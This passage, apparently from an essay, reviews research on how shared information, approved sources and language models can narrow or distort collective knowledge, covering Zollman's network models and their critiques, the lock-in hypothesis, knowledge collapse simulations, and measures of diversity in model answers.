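Someone also has to produce that evidence, and researchers mostly test ideas they still think promising. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. They already know how well the old one works, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, and each uses the treatment they think is better, so only two of them test the new one.

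The new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it. Each researcher thinks an unfavorable result has a 40 percent chance if the treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. If all four share the results, their estimates fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent. Nobody then uses the new treatment again, so they get no further evidence that could correct the mistake. The chance of two unfavorable results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 56 percent, and she would have run another test.

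Zollman then simulated larger groups with random starting beliefs, running each arrangement 10,000 times. The simulated researchers used Bayes' rule to update their beliefs from their own results and those of their connections. Groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment most often. Groups in which everyone saw everyone's results found it least often, but were much faster when they did. A ring with one extra-connected person at the centre came in between. Among all possible networks of three to six people, those with fewer links generally learned more slowly but more reliably, because a run of bad luck affected only nearby researchers and somebody elsewhere kept testing.

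In 2010 Zollman published a version of the model in which stubborn initial opinions helped keep groups from abandoning the better option, much as sparse links did. But groups with both stubborn opinions and sparse links could stay divided indefinitely. Groups therefore benefit from transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to teams of many kinds.

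These models offer only an analogy with approved lists, because the simulated researchers share raw results and no authority chooses what they may read. The analogy is closest where a list affects what people try next. If every doctor's chatbot recommended the same approved treatment and nobody ran trials of the alternative, an early mistake could last because nobody would have the data to expose it. Asking a chatbot about a passport fee produces no new evidence about the fee, so the models don't apply to that kind of question.

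### Doubts about the effect

Zollman's simulations gave the old treatment a success rate of 50 percent and the new one 50.1 percent, so the two were very hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of the simulations with other values. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent and above.

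The advantage also shrank as groups grew or collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment 99.12 percent of the time, in 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it, but needed 1,977 rounds. If a round took a month, the ring would take over 160 years longer to raise the success rate by 0.88 percentage points.

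Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less helps only when the group is small, the data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Even then, they prefer other remedies, such as having researchers keep exploring unpopular options or requiring more data to reject a theory. They also cite a model in which better-connected groups do better when some participants are biased and try to sway everyone else. Keeping people ignorant of each other's evidence would therefore probably help a party attempting capture.

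The best-known historical example, the decades-long neglect of bacteria as the cause of most stomach ulcers, has problems too. According to the usual account, researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis because of a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, who used an unsuitable stain and found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the hypothesis, so his widely read mistake can't have been the main cause. They doubt that historians will easily find a replacement example.

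The idea still has some support. In the survey *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity matters mainly for hard problems, slows agreement and can polarise a community. Several laboratory experiments have found that groups searching for a solution sometimes do better when members see less of each other's work.

The same survey describes information cascades, another way shared information can mislead. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose the first three all announce red. The fourth draws two blues and one red but sensibly announces red as well, since the earlier announcements outweigh one draw. From then on everyone can announce red whatever they draw, and a hundred announcements may rest on the evidence of two or three people. In this case the group would do better by sharing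 more, with everyone showing their marbles. Similarly, if an approved agency publishes its data along with its conclusion, outsiders can add up the evidence themselves.

### An AI that learns from the people it advises

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to language models. They worry about a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users, and then learns them again in a more confident form.

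Their formal model has one AI and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user takes private measurements and also consults the AI, which has combined everybody's beliefs. Users treat the AI's answer as separate evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence again and again. If λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight that users give the AI's, the group becomes certain of a wrong value whenever

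(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

At or below 1, it finds the truth. With 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1.

A "wrong value" in the theorem is any value that differs from the truth, however slightly, so the error could be small. Qiu and colleagues concede that people may give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and independent sources of AI capability work against the effect.

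They then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and used the same model as a central authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a combined one for everyone to consult. The group ended up near one extreme on each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and most of the topics were at least partly about values, so the result shows a loss of diversity rather than convergence on an error.

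The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations from 167,062 users of a ChatGPT mirror site. Over the year studied, the range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages narrowed among GPT-4 users and widened among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three model updates they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed less diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred.

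An approved source partly resembles a central authority that everybody trusts, but a plain approved list lacks the feedback loop in which the authority also learns from the people who trust it. For example, officials don't update a government page on passport fees based on what its readers believe. A loop could form if officials began drafting their guidance with a chatbot that relied on their previous guidance, and then took the chatbot's agreement as confirmation.

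### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models what happens when AI makes common knowledge easier to get but not rare knowledge. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution with familiar ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can each pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or do neither. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to sample from the tails if they realise that others are neglecting to do so.

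Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 with no discount on AI samples, 0.22 with a 20 percent discount, and 0.40 at half price. Peterson writes in the abstract that the 20 percent discount puts public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. In the text, Peterson gives a ratio of 3.2 for half price, which is inconsistent with the measured gaps because 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

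These numbers depend heavily on how narrow the AI is. In the default version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40 percent of the distribution. When it covers everything within two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. The damage is also smaller if people learn quickly what rare knowledge is worth, and it keeps growing only if each generation assumes the knowledge it inherits is all there is. An approved list could serve as the cheap source, particularly if it held only the standard works on a subject, but Peterson didn't model one.

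The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) propose a different mechanism in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. If an AI agent gives them advice fitted to their own situation, they make less effort and the community's knowledge suffers. In the worst case, according to the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), society's useful general knowledge gradually disappears.

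*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this kind of collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort, which the model doesn't measure, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. The second objection looks strong. The essay still describes the risk as serious and recommends investing in the institutions that collect and check human knowledge.

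Other work suggests how a population might avoid preserving errors through copying. Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads, but as more people copy, fewer are left to notice when the world changes. In the model behind Rogers' paradox, the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports on simulations by Collins and others that add an AI that tracks the population's average. The paradox persisted, but it no longer held when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer failed. That supports contestation, though again by analogy. An approved source does less harm if users can tell when its answer has failed them and can look elsewhere.

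### Are models' answers getting narrower?

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that most of the newer models they tested made a wider range of claims than older ones, whereas a collapse already under way might be expected to narrow that range. They gave 27 models, released between 2022 and 2025, 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

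Their measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. It gives the effective number of different claims. A model that made four claims equally often would score 4, while one that made the first claim 97 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each would score about 1.2.

Diversity rose over time in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest of the models in the study, with an average of 2,621, but the top results of a simple Google search scored 3,110. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with the English and local-language editions of Wikipedia, and for five of them the claims matched the English edition better.

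The retrieval results come closest to testing an approved list. Models that could look up documents made a wider range of claims than the same models working from memory, and the gain was larger for countries with more diverse search results (correlation 0.73). A narrow approved list would therefore probably narrow the answers. However, the study did not restrict the documents to approved publishers, and its measure counts false claims the same as true ones, so a list that removed 50 invented cures would lower the score while improving the answers.

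### Diverse sources, independent sources and diverse answers

An operator can have diverse sources, independent sources or varied answers without having the other two. Ten newspapers of different political leanings are diverse sources, but if they all print the same news agency report, they are not independent on that story. Five laboratories that separately measure the boiling point of water are independent, and their answers should agree. A chatbot can also vary its answers by rewording a single source, which is why *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only differences in valid knowledge, not in phrasing.

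The majority calculation depends mostly on independence, which is the hardest of the three to check. Diversity of answers is the easiest to measure but is a poor goal on its own. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) accepts that uniform output isn't a problem in itself, but warns that when a few models distribute most knowledge, the companies behind them decide what spreads. Variety between models may help, as the title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) claims, but models trained on much the same text could still share that text's errors.

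To check whether sources are independent, an operator has to find out where each one got its information. An agency may have run its own study, reviewed other people's or repeated another agency's summary. Tracing this is becoming harder. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which is about models that retrieve their own earlier writing, gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article by hand. Software that detects AI text would pass the article because a person wrote it. The article would then seem to be an independent source when a chatbot later retrieved it, even though the list came from a chatbot.
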